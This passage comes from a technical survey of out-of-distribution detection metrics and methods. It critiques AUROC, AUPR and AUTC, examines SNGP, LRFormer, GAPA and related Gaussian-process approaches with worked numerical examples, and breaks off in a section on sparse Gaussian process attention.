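The argument for AUPR is that a small FPR can still mean many false alarms when ID images are plentiful, because FPR divides false alarms by the number of ID images. With 10 OOD images among 10,000 ID ones, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% looks excellent on a ROC curve, but it raises 100 false alarms for 9 correct ones, a precision of 8%. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) and *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) both make this argument, and in OOD detection *GOLD* and *What Information Matters?* warn that AUROC can be over-optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. The usual citation is Davis and Goadrich's 2006 paper on the relation between ROC and precision-recall curves.

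McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the step from this observation to the claim that AUPR is the better metric whenever positives are rare. They rewrite both areas as averages over the scores of the positive images. With OOD positive and $t$ running over the OOD scores,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=1-\mathbb E_t\big[\mathrm{FPR}(t)\big],$$

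$$\mathrm{AUPR}=1-P(\mathrm{ID})\;\mathbb E_t\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{P(s>t)}\right].$$

The constant $P(\mathrm{ID})$ is the same for every detector on a given test set. The metrics differ because of the denominator, the share of all images that score above $t$. That share is small at high thresholds, so AUPR penalises a false alarm near the top of the ranking more than one lower down, while AUROC weights both equally.

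The original detector ranks two neighbouring pairs of the eight images in the wrong order. It places the ID image at 0.7 above the OOD image at 0.6, and the ID image at 0.4 above the OOD image at 0.3. Correcting either pair raises AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88. Correcting the higher pair raises AUPR from 0.85 to 0.92, while correcting the lower pair raises it to 0.89. With ten copies of each ID image, AUPR starts at 0.60 and rises to 0.79 if the higher pair is corrected or 0.63 if the lower one is. AUPR's emphasis on the top of the ranking is therefore stronger when OOD images are rare, but whether that emphasis is desirable depends on how harmful each type of error is.

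McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUPR where false alarms are expensive and only the highest-ranked cases will get attention, as when a laboratory selects a few molecules for costly trials. They recommend AUROC where missing a case is more dangerous, as in early cancer screening, and where the eventual use is unknown. They argue that a metric used for comparison needs to reward the right improvements and that its absolute level does not matter, so they reject the complaint that AUROC looks too high when positives are rare.

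They also prove that AUPR can favour improvements in the group where positives are more common, for a model that is well calibrated on the group with few positives. In simulations where the two groups had positive rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by AUPR helped the 5% group and, in one set-up, made AUROC worse for the 1% group. The effect was mild on four real datasets, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar positive rates.

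In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, McDermott and colleagues found 424 that claimed AUPR is better than AUROC under class imbalance. Of these, 167 gave no citation for the claim, and 135 of the other 257 cited only works that do not make it. The papers most often misattributed the claim to Davis and Goadrich. According to McDermott and colleagues, Davis and Goadrich argued that the precision-recall curve can be more informative, but did not argue that the area under it is the better metric.

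The reply is persuasive for comparing OOD detectors, and the design of the benchmarks strengthens it. The case for AUPR assumes that OOD images are rare, but they make up 72% of the images in the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test. The share in such a test depends on the sizes of two public datasets, not on how often a working system meets unfamiliar images. A realistic share would give AUPR-Out a practical meaning, and a later section discusses how the precision of alarms in deployment depends on that share. Changing the share can also change how methods rank. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods that predict missing connections in networks, compares AUPR rankings on balanced test sets and on sets with one positive to ten negatives, and warns that conclusions from the balanced sets may be wrong for the imbalanced problem.

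### What the areas conceal

An AUROC of 100% means only that some threshold separates the two datasets perfectly. It doesn't show how wide the gap is or where the threshold lies. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated detectors with equal AUROCs but very different score histograms. For one detector, the ID and OOD scores lay at opposite ends of the scale, so almost any threshold would have worked. For another, the scores were crowded together, and a small shift in the threshold would have caused many errors.

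Each AUROC covers one OOD dataset, but a deployed detector must use a single threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues examined this mismatch with two detectors trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP. SNGP is a network with an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of CIFAR-10 images, then kept it fixed for every OOD dataset.

| OOD dataset | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: OOD images missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: OOD images missed |
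|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.11% | 4.30% | 97.38% | 14.11% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.89% | 11.40% | 99.09% | 5.02% |
| SVHN | 89.90% | 50.92% | 99.06% | 4.95% |

A detector with an AUROC of nearly 90% missed half of the house numbers in SVHN. With the threshold instead set on CIFAR-100, at the point where the two error rates were equal, ODIN missed only 17.00% of SVHN but flagged 19.56% of familiar images, while SNGP flagged 16.22%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on ID data or a separate validation set, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images will turn up. In the original ODIN experiments, however, Liang and colleagues tuned the method's temperature and pixel change on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset.

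To measure separation directly, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1, plots the false positive and false negative rates against the threshold, and averages the areas under the two curves:

$$\mathrm{AUTC}=\frac{\mathrm{AUFPR}+\mathrm{AUFNR}}{2}.$$

A lower AUTC is better, and a random detector gets 0.5. The area under the false positive curve is the mean ID score, and the area under the false negative curve is one minus the mean OOD score. AUTC is the average of the two areas, or (1 − (mean OOD score − mean ID score)) / 2. It therefore depends on the scale of the scores, a limitation acknowledged in the paper that introduced it. Dividing the eight entropies by 2.30, the maximum for ten classes, gives an AUTC of 0.42, while dividing them by 1.1, the largest value observed, gives 0.33, even though the order of the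 images is the same. A difference in AUTC between two methods may therefore reflect how they scale their scores as much as how well they separate the images.

*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, has since adopted AUTC. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) proposes a related metric for anomaly detection, the integral of TPR minus FPR over a limited range of thresholds. It sets this range using only the scores of normal samples, because a working system has no labelled anomalies. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, the integral would equal one minus twice the AUTC, so the choice of range is the main new element.

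AUROC and AUPR also don't show which ID images cause the errors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) computes AUROC separately for correctly classified and misclassified ID images. For at least one detector, AUROC falls sharply when only the misclassified ID images are used. Such a detector's scores depend partly on how hard an image is to classify, so a more accurate classifier can raise the detector's AUROC without any change in how it scores OOD images.

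The choice of ID images also affects the earliest results. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe their ID images both as the whole test set and as only the correctly classified part of it. Their chance levels fit the second description. Both test sets have 10,000 images, but chance AUPR against Gaussian noise, with ID as the positive class, was 49% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100, where the classifier made about four times as many errors. Leaving out misclassified images removes many of the ID images with the highest uncertainty, so these baseline AUROCs are probably higher than they would be on the full test sets.

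## Gaussian process output layers and distance from the training data

A model is distance-aware if its uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, defined this property and designed SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, to provide it. In their definition, some summary of the prediction, such as its entropy or variance, is a monotonic function $v$ of the average squared distance to the training inputs $x'$:

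$$u(x)=v\big(d(x)\big),\qquad d(x)=\mathbb E_{x'}\lVert x-x'\rVert^2.$$

They justify it with a worst-case argument. Training data reveal nothing about the correct labels for inputs from elsewhere, so suppose those labels are as unfavourable to the model as possible. Under two common measures of error, the Brier score and the log loss, the best prediction is then

$$p(y|x)=p_{\mathrm{ID}}(y|x)\,P(\mathrm{ID})+\frac1K\,P(\mathrm{OOD}).$$

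The model should use its classifier's predictions for in-distribution (ID) inputs and give every class the same probability for out-of-distribution inputs. This requires estimating how likely an input is to be ID, and distance from the training data can substitute for that estimate.

Taken literally, the formula for $d(x)$ with Euclidean distance gives the squared distance to the mean of the training data, plus a constant. For data with several classes, the useful quantity is instead the distance to the nearest training inputs. If half the training inputs lie at −3 and half at 3, the point 0, where there is no data, gets $d=9$, while the training inputs themselves get $d=18$. By contrast, a GP with an RBF kernel, which Liu, Lin and colleagues give as the classic distance-aware model, has variance close to 0 at the two training locations and almost 1 between them.

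### One observation, and how features collapse

With one noiseless observation at 0 and an RBF kernel with a length scale of 1, the GP variance at an input $x$ is

$$1-e^{-x^2}.$$

This is 0 at the observation, 0.22 at $x=0.5$, 0.63 at $x=1$ and 0.9999 at $x=3$. Beyond about $x=4.2$ it rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so all inputs farther away than that get the same value and cannot be ranked.

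The length scale therefore has to suit the data. After layer normalisation, and before any learned rescaling, a ViT-B class token has a norm of about 28, and two uncorrelated tokens are about 39 apart. With a length scale of 1, their similarity is effectively zero, so nearly every test image, in-distribution or not, would get the full variance.

In a deep kernel, the GP receives the network's features $h(x)$ instead of the input. Its variance can therefore be low for an OOD image if the network maps that image close to the training features, which researchers call feature collapse. For example, if the network maps an OOD image from $x=3$ to a feature value of 0.5, the variance is 0.22 instead of 0.9999. If the network maps the image to 0, the variance is 0.

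Ordinary training does little to prevent a network from mapping unfamiliar inputs close to training inputs. Suppose two classes differ only in the first of two coordinates. A network that keeps that coordinate and drops the other can classify the training data perfectly, but it maps an unfamiliar input at (0.5, 10) to 0.5, close to the 0 it gives a training input at (0, 0). Liu, Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put a GP on a 12-layer network trained on two crescent-shaped classes. The model's uncertainty still depended on how close an input was to the decision boundary. They suggest this was probably because the network could discard information it didn't need for classification.

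They therefore add a second condition, that the network roughly preserve distances. For some positive constants $L_1<1<L_2$ and any two inputs,

$$L_1\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\le\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\le L_2\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert.$$

The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from moving the features a long way.

### SNGP step by step

SNGP gets the distance bounds from residual connections. A residual block computes $x+g(x)$. If $g$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times the change in its input, with $\alpha<1$, the block can shrink a distance to no less than $1-\alpha$ of its original size. With $\alpha=0.5$, two points that start 10 apart are still at least 5 apart after one block, and the GP variance stays near 1.

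SNGP limits $g$ by applying spectral normalisation after every training step. It estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if this factor exceeds a limit $c$. If the factor is 3 and $c$ is 0.9, SNGP multiplies the matrix by 0.3.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, because the lower bound for $B$ blocks is $(1-\alpha)^B$. With 12 blocks and $\alpha=0.5$, a distance of 10 could shrink to 0.0024, which gives a variance of about 0.000006. The limit used in practice may also be too high for the proof to apply, as the experiments in *probly* (2026) run SNGP with a limit of 6.0. The proof also covers only distance between raw inputs, which for images are pixel values. Liu, Lin and colleagues argue that the two bounds together encourage a more meaningful distance, but this is an expectation about training, not part of the theorem.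 *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* likewise presents the benefit of spectral normalisation as a claim by SNGP's designers.

The next step replaces the final linear layer with an approximate GP. An exact GP would compare each image with every training image, so SNGP uses random Fourier features instead:

$$\Phi(h)=\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh+b).$$

The entries of $W$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution and those of $b$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, and both stay fixed. On average, the product $\Phi(h)^\top\Phi(h')$ equals the RBF kernel $e^{-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2}$. With $D=1024$, the value Liu, Lin and colleagues use, the estimated similarity of two distant images is typically off by about 0.03. Each logit is a linear function of $\Phi$, $f_k=\Phi^\top\beta_k$, with a standard normal prior on the weights $\beta_k$.

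SNGP then needs a posterior for those weights. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights finds the most probable values $\hat\beta_k$. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around them, with a width set by the curvature of the log posterior:

$$\hat\Sigma_k^{-1}=I+\sum_i w_{ik}\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top,\qquad w_{ik}=p_{ik}(1-p_{ik}).$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability the trained model assigns to class $k$ for training image $i$. One pass through the data in the final epoch is enough to compute the sum.

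A training image that the model classifies with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.0099 to the sum, while one at 0.5 adds 0.25. If $\Phi$ has length 1, one confident image lowers the variance at its own location from 1 to 0.99. Lowering it to 0.02 would take 5,000 identical confident images, which is the number of training images in a CIFAR-10 class. The variance depends partly on the labels, because they affect the fitted probabilities, unlike the variance in GP regression with a fixed kernel. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* uses a simpler version that drops the probability weights and gives all classes the same variance.

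For a test image, SNGP computes a mean $\Phi^\top\hat\beta_k$ and a variance $v_k=\Phi^\top\hat\Sigma_k\Phi$ for each logit, then averages the softmax over that Gaussian. Liu, Lin and colleagues drew 10 samples for this. They draw them only at the output, so the image goes through the network once. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes a faster option that shrinks the logits according to their variance and needs no samples. A common form is

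$$f_k\;\to\;\frac{f_k}{\sqrt{1+\pi v_k/8}}.$$

Higher variance alone has little effect on a confident prediction. For two classes with logits (4, 0), raising both variances from 0.02 to 1 lowers the top probability only from 0.98 to 0.97. Far from the training data, an exact GP's mean also returns to 0, and this change in the mean brings the class probabilities close to uniform. Feature collapse is harmful because it both keeps the variance low and leaves the mean where it would be for a familiar image.

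Liu, Lin and colleagues use the Dempster–Shafer score, $K/(K+\sum_k e^{f_k})$, for detection. It ranks images exactly as the energy score does when both use the same logits.

### What each part of SNGP adds

The experiments used Wide ResNet-28-10, a convolutional network, for images and BERT, a language model, for text, but did not include a ViT. Two reduced versions of the method show the separate effects of spectral normalisation and the GP layer. The table gives AUPR.

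| Model | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| GP layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

The CIFAR-100 results fit the theory well. Neither spectral normalisation nor the GP output layer helps alone, but together they raise AUPR by about 0.04 against SVHN and 0.06 against CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to explain in terms of distance, because spectral normalisation with an ordinary linear output layer gives most of the gain against SVHN. The plain network's AUPR of 0.781 is unusually low. The same network with random dropout at test time reached 0.971, so most of the apparent gain over the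 plain network doesn't require a GP.

SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3.91 for the plain network and 38.10 for the ensemble. But it cannot express everything an ensemble can. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* points out that a Gaussian around one trained solution does not capture disagreement between separate solutions. A longer SNGP paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), says the method was meant to be a simple, practical baseline, not a closer approximation to the exact GP.

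### Why attention breaks the distance bounds

SNGP's proof requires each residual branch to be Lipschitz, meaning that there is a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Dot-product attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work by Kim and colleagues for this result.

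No single constant bounds how fast the output of dot-product self-attention can change with its input. For example, suppose there are three tokens of one number each, 0, $M$ and $-M$, and all the learned matrices equal 1. The first token's query is 0, so it gives each token a weight of one third and its output is 0. If the first token moves slightly away from 0, its products with the other two move in opposite directions, and the weights shift towards the token with the larger product. The output changes at a rate of $(2M^2+1)/3$ per unit of movement, which is 1 for $M=1$, 67 for $M=10$ and 6,667 for $M=100$.

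In a real ViT, layer normalisation limits the size of the tokens before they reach the attention step, so a trained model can have a finite Lipschitz constant, though it may be very large. The theorem removes SNGP's guarantee but does not show that ViT features collapse. Applying spectral normalisation inside attention as a fix makes training extremely slow, according to earlier work that Ye and colleagues cite.

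Their model, LRFormer, is a ViT that replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance between query and key:

$$S_{ij}=-\frac{\alpha\,\lVert q_i-k_j\rVert^2}{\lVert Q\rVert_F\;\max_m\lVert x_m\rVert}.$$

The denominator is the overall size of the query matrix $Q$ times the length of the longest token. Softmax then turns $S_{ij}$ into attention weights as usual. Expanding the square gives $2q_i^\top k_j-\lVert q_i\rVert^2-\lVert k_j\rVert^2$. The query's length is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax, so the main change from dot-product attention is a penalty on long keys. In the three-token example with $M=10$, using the squared distance without the denominator cuts the rate of change from 67 to 1, because the first token gives almost no weight to the two distant ones.

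A small value of the factor $\alpha$ loses information, while a large one weakens the limit. In a test on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 56% at $\alpha=1$, 66% at 100 and 62% at 1,000. The model can also use an SNGP-style GP as its output layer.

Ye and colleagues derive an upper limit for a whole layer, but distance awareness also requires a lower limit, which prevents feature collapse. Layer normalisation makes a lower limit difficult to guarantee because it removes a vector's scale, so a long vector and its double produce almost identical outputs. The upper limit is also very loose because it includes a factor of $\max|\gamma|\,N/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for each normalisation step, where $\gamma$ is a learned scale, $N$ is the vector's length and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $\gamma=1$, $N=768$ and a typical $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, the factor is 768,000.

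### LRFormer's results

The main comparison reports AUPR for all four dataset pairs.

| ID vs OOD | LRFormer | SNGP | Ensemble of 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.905 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.955 | 0.923 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.777 | 0.801 | 0.780 |

The SNGP and ensemble figures come from Liu, Lin and colleagues, so the table compares a ViT with convolutional networks trained under a different procedure. LRFormer also classified CIFAR-100 more accurately than SNGP (85.2% against 79.9%), which may explain some of its lead when SVHN is the out-of-distribution dataset. On CIFAR-10, its leads over SNGP are smaller than the reported spread of 0.01. When the model is trained on CIFAR-100 and the out-of-distribution dataset is the similar-looking CIFAR-10, LRFormer did worse than SNGP despite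 its higher accuracy.

A second experiment is fairer because every method uses a six-layer transformer. It also reports AUROC, but only against SVHN, so the paper gives no AUROC for LRFormer on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 or the reverse.

| Model | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: AUPR | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.755 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.870 |
| Transformer with SNGP | 0.828 | 0.896 | 0.813 | 0.893 |
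| LRFormer | 0.850 | 0.908 | 0.842 | 0.917 |
| LRFormer, pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.913 | 0.950 | 0.869 | 0.932 |

SNGP clearly improves on the standard transformer, although the proof that it preserves distances does not cover dot-product attention. LRFormer improves AUROC over SNGP by a further 0.02 on CIFAR-10, which is within the reported spreads of 0.03 and 0.05, and by 0.03 on CIFAR-100, where each model's spread is 0.01. Pre-training raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 0.06, nearly three times the gain from replacing SNGP with LRFormer, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

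*Plex* (Tran et al., 2022) puts GP output layers on large ViTs pre-trained on many more kinds of image than the ID dataset contains. A good detection score could come from the pre-trained features, the GP layer or both. Separating their effects requires a comparison with the same pre-trained model using an ordinary output layer.

### Adding uncertainty to a trained network

Unlike SNGP and LRFormer, which change how a network is trained, Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA) keeps a trained network's weights fixed and puts GPs on its activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside each layer. The first version, *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (2025), attached a one-dimensional GP to each neuron in the first layer. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues,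 2026) extended the method to other layers and larger models.

GAPA first runs the training images through the network and stores the inputs $z$ to a chosen activation function $\phi$. It then fits a GP with prior mean $\phi$, treating the values $\phi(z)$ at the stored points as observations. Because these observations equal the prior mean, the posterior mean is still $\phi$ everywhere, while the posterior variance grows with distance from the stored points.

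To reduce computation, GAPA compresses the stored points into cluster centres and uses only the 50 nearest centres for each test input. Dropping the others can raise the variance but never lower it. Bergna and colleagues set the length scale from the median distance between training inputs, which keeps the kernel from being zero almost everywhere.

The variance then passes through the rest of the network. A linear layer multiplies each incoming variance by the square of the corresponding weight and adds the results. An activation function multiplies the variance by the square of its slope. For ReLU, the slope is 0 on negative inputs, so the variance there becomes 0. At the output, GAPA shrinks each logit according to its variance, using the SNGP formula above. The method preserves the mean logits exactly, but shrinking them can change the predicted class. With logits of 2.0 and 1.9 and variances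 of 3 and 0, the first logit shrinks to 1.36 and the prediction changes to the second class. Accuracy did not change in the reported image experiments.

Bergna and colleagues tested four convolutional ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD dataset. The table gives AUROC.

| Method | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-44 | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.876 | 0.909 | 0.885 | 0.924 |
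| SNGP | 0.875 | 0.890 | 0.901 | 0.940 |
| GAPA | 0.907 | 0.926 | 0.931 | 0.953 |
| VaLLA | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.928 | 0.960 |

VaLLA, a variational form of the Laplace approximation, did better than GAPA on three of the four networks, but on ResNet-56 it took 364 seconds at test time, compared with 3.3 seconds for GAPA. The comparison did not include a near-OOD image dataset or a ViT. GAPA has rules for passing variance through self-attention, and Bergna and colleagues used them on the language model LLaMA-3.2-3B, so a ViT version looks feasible.

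Lin, Patane and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes*, use inducing points to model uncertainty in the network's weights. Their method, FiD-GP, uses a small matrix of inducing weights $U$ in place of the full weight matrix. A normalising flow, a learned invertible function that reshapes a simple distribution, allows the posterior for $U$ to be non-Gaussian. To score an image, FiD-GP multiplies a layer's features by the gradient of the loss, using a predicted label because the true one is unknown. It then measures how much of the result lies outside the space spanned by $U$. The score requires a backward pass as well as a forward one.

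With ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, FiD-GP reached an AUROC of 99.9% against both SVHN and CIFAR-10. BatchEnsemble, a lightweight form of ensemble, reached 91.1% against SVHN and 83.4% against CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues did not test a ViT in their classification experiments.

A near-perfect result on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 needs independent confirmation. Under the accompanying theorem, every OOD image will score above every ID image if a margin $S$ is more than twice an error term. But $S$ is a minimum over all inputs of unit length, whether ID or OOD, so it doesn't measure anything specific to OOD images. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the condition holds, and rely on measured values of about 0.15 for the margin and 0.03 for the error. In their plot for this pair, all the scores lie between about 0.060 and 0.061. A gap that narrow could also come from a small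 difference in how the two datasets were prepared or batched.

### Does feature distance track unfamiliarity?

Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, provide a more direct test because they fit GPs to the features of an already trained network without constraining distances. They fit one GP per class to predict that class's logit from a 32-dimensional layer. The detection score is the average KL divergence between the GP's prediction for the test image and its predictions for held-out training images of the same predicted class. They set the threshold using only ID images. They tested two convolutional networks, a DenseNet for MNIST and a ResNet for ten ImageNet classes.

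With MNIST as ID and a threshold that accepted 95% of its digits, the method rejected 76% of FashionMNIST clothing images and essentially all CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, as expected if feature distance tracked unfamiliarity. The ImageNet results were very different, again with about 95% of ID images accepted.

| OOD dataset | Share of OOD images rejected |
|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 51% |
| Textures | 42% |
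| LSUN scenes, resized | 37% |
| iSUN scenes | 34% |
| Places365 | 31% |
| SVHN | 18% |

The detector missed 82% of the house numbers, even though they look less like ImageNet photographs than the scenes do. A theorem in the same paper shows that the detector flags any image whose features are far enough from the training features. The features of the missed house numbers must therefore have been closer than that, as expected if feature collapse occurred.

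The AUROCs in this paper are less informative than the rejection rates. Unlike a true AUROC, they change with the threshold, and they are close to the average of the ID acceptance rate and the OOD rejection rate at one threshold. The 0.56 for SVHN is therefore not comparable with an ordinary AUROC. Chen and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.02 on SVHN for the energy score, one of the baselines, which would become 0.98 if the score were negated. Either the sign was wrong or the network gave images of house numbers much larger logits than images from its own classes. In both cases the energy score separated the two datasets almost perfectly, so the table is poor evidence that the GP is the better detector.

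A Mahalanobis detector reached 0.94 on the same pair, but it had the advantage of labelled OOD examples. This suggests that the network kept information that distinguished house numbers from ImageNet images, and that the GP's 32 features or its kernel did not use it.

Constraining the network to preserve distances does not reliably improve out-of-distribution detection. In the GAPA experiments, SNGP's AUROC was about 0.016 higher than the plain network's on ResNet-44 and ResNet-56, no higher on ResNet-20, and 0.019 lower on ResNet-32. If distances between SNGP's features had reflected how unfamiliar an input was, images of house numbers should have been easy to separate from CIFAR-10 on all four networks.

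Distance also depends on the reference data. In the LLaMA experiment, Bergna and colleagues stored activations from Wikipedia text and treated general web text as OOD, although they noted that LLaMA had probably seen such text in training. The detector measured distance only from the stored sample, so it could not determine what the model had learned earlier. A pre-trained ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 has the same problem, since an image can be far from the ten CIFAR-10 classes and still resemble thousands of pre-training images.

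## Attention as a sparse Gaussian process

A GP output layer measures distance only in the features of the last layer, so it cannot recover anything that earlier layers discarded. Sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA), which Chen and Li presented at ICLR 2023, puts GPs inside the attention layers instead, so every token has a variance as well as a value in each layer. If the tokens of unfamiliar images have larger variances, the final class probabilities should vary more from one sample to the next. Their average should then have higher predictive entropy, which serves as the detection score.

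### From softmax weights to a kernel

Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, describe self-attention as a kernel smoother, a statistical method that estimates a quantity at one point by averaging its values at other points according to their similarity. For a query $q_i$, with keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$, the output is

$$\mathrm{SA}(q_i)=\sum_j\frac{\kappa(q_i,k_j)}{\sum_{j'}\kappa(q_i,k_{j'})}\,v_j.$$

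Choosing $\kappa(q,k)=\exp(q^\top k/\sqrt{D_h})$ gives ordinary attention, but other similarity functions fit the same formula. Tsai and colleagues tried several on language tasks and found that the RBF kernel did about as well as the exponential, while a plain dot product failed to converge. They attribute the failure to negative similarities, which a smoother cannot use as weights.

SGPA requires $\kappa$ to be a valid GP kernel and leaves out the denominator. If $K_{qk}$ is the table of similarities between all queries and all keys, and $V$ holds one value vector per row, the output is

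$$F=K_{qk}V.$$

Without the denominator, the output depends on how similar the tokens are in absolute terms. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 give normalised weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and so do similarities of 0.002 and 0.001. Kernel attention gives different outputs in the two cases. The energy score similarly keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes.

### The attention output as a posterior mean

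If the function values at a sparse GP's inducing points $Z$ have mean $\mathbf m_u$ and covariance $S_u$, its posterior mean at inputs $X$ is $K_{XZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mathbf m_u$. Chen and Li take the queries as the inputs and the keys as the inducing points, which gives

$$\mathbf m=K_{qk}K_{kk}^{-1}\mathbf m_u.$$

If $\mathbf v=K_{kk}^{-1}\mathbf m_u$, this becomes $K_{qk}\mathbf v$, which is one column of the kernel attention output. Each column of $V$ belongs to a separate GP, so a head with value vectors of length 64 contains 64 GPs that share a kernel.

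The entries of $\mathbf v$ are coefficients, not the function's values at the keys. For example, suppose two keys have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and entries of 1 and 0 in $\mathbf v$. Then $\mathbf m_u=K_{kk}\mathbf v=(1,\,0.5)$, so the function's mean at the second key is 0.5, even though that key's entry in $\mathbf v$ is 0.

The match is an algebraic identity, and it does not show that transformers were performing Bayesian inference all along. The mean is the same for every choice of $S_u$, and an ordinary network has no $S_u$. SGPA adds one, and with it the sparse GP's posterior covariance:

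$$\Sigma=K_{qq}+K_{qk}K_{kk}^{-1}(S_u-K_{kk})K_{kk}^{-1}K_{kq}.$$

### Why queries and keys share a projection

An ordinary ViT computes queries and keys with different matrices, $W_q$ and $W_k$, so the similarity of token 1 to token 2 can differ from that of token 2 to token 1. Suppose the two tokens have queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) and keys (0, 0) and (1, 0). The first query's similarity to the second key is $e^1\approx2.72$ without the scaling factor, while the second query's similarity to the first key is $e^0=1$. These similarities cannot be covariances, because the covariance of $f_1$ with $f_2$ equals the covariance of $f_2$ with $f_1$.

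SGPA therefore sets $W_q=W_k$, so each token's query equals its key and the similarity between two tokens is the same in both directions. According to *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a symmetric kernel requires this constraint, but it reduces what the transformer can express.

Whether queries and keys must share a projection depends on what the GP takes as input. An RBF or exponential kernel gives a valid covariance between any two points in the space of projected vectors, so a GP on that space could use different projections for queries and keys, and the formulas above would still hold. A GP over the tokens themselves requires a shared projection because each token has only one location.

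Sharing the projection made little difference in the language experiments of Tsai and colleagues. On German-to-English translation, it lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 33.98 to 33.78 with the exponential kernel and from 34.26 to 34.14 with the RBF kernel. On text prediction, perplexity, for which lower is better, fell from 24.10 to 24.01 with the exponential kernel and rose from 24.13 to 24.21 with the RBF kernel. These models processed text and kept the normalised weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about SGPA on images. Later designs avoid the restriction. KEP-SVGP, for example, uses two GPs, as *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) explains.

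### The cost of using each image's own keys

In this first version of SGPA, each image has its own inducing points, so the model must compute a new inverse $K_{kk}^{-1}$ for each image in every head of every layer. For $T$ tokens, each inversion takes on the order of $T^3$ operations. In a model the size of ViT-B/16, with 197 tokens, that is about 7.6 million operations per head and 1.1 billion for all 144 heads. Doubling the image's height and width would raise $T$ to 785 and multiply the number of operations by about 63. SNGP avoids these per-image inversions by reusing one covariance for every test image.

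The covariance $S_u$ adds another $T$ by $T$ entries for each output dimension. Because it describes the keys of one image, the model must either store a separate $S_u$ for every training image or compute one from the tokens. Only the second option works for a new test image.

The formula has another weakness that matters more for detection. When queries and keys coincide, $K_{qq}$, $K_{qk}$ and $K_{kk}$ are all the same matrix $K$, and the covariance reduces to

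$$\Sigma=K+(S_u-K)=S_u.$$

The kernel no longer appears in the variance, so a token's variance is whatever the model assigned to it through $S_u$, whether or not the token resembles the training data. Because the inducing points all come from the test image, they provide no fixed reference for measuring unfamiliarity.

### Global inducing points

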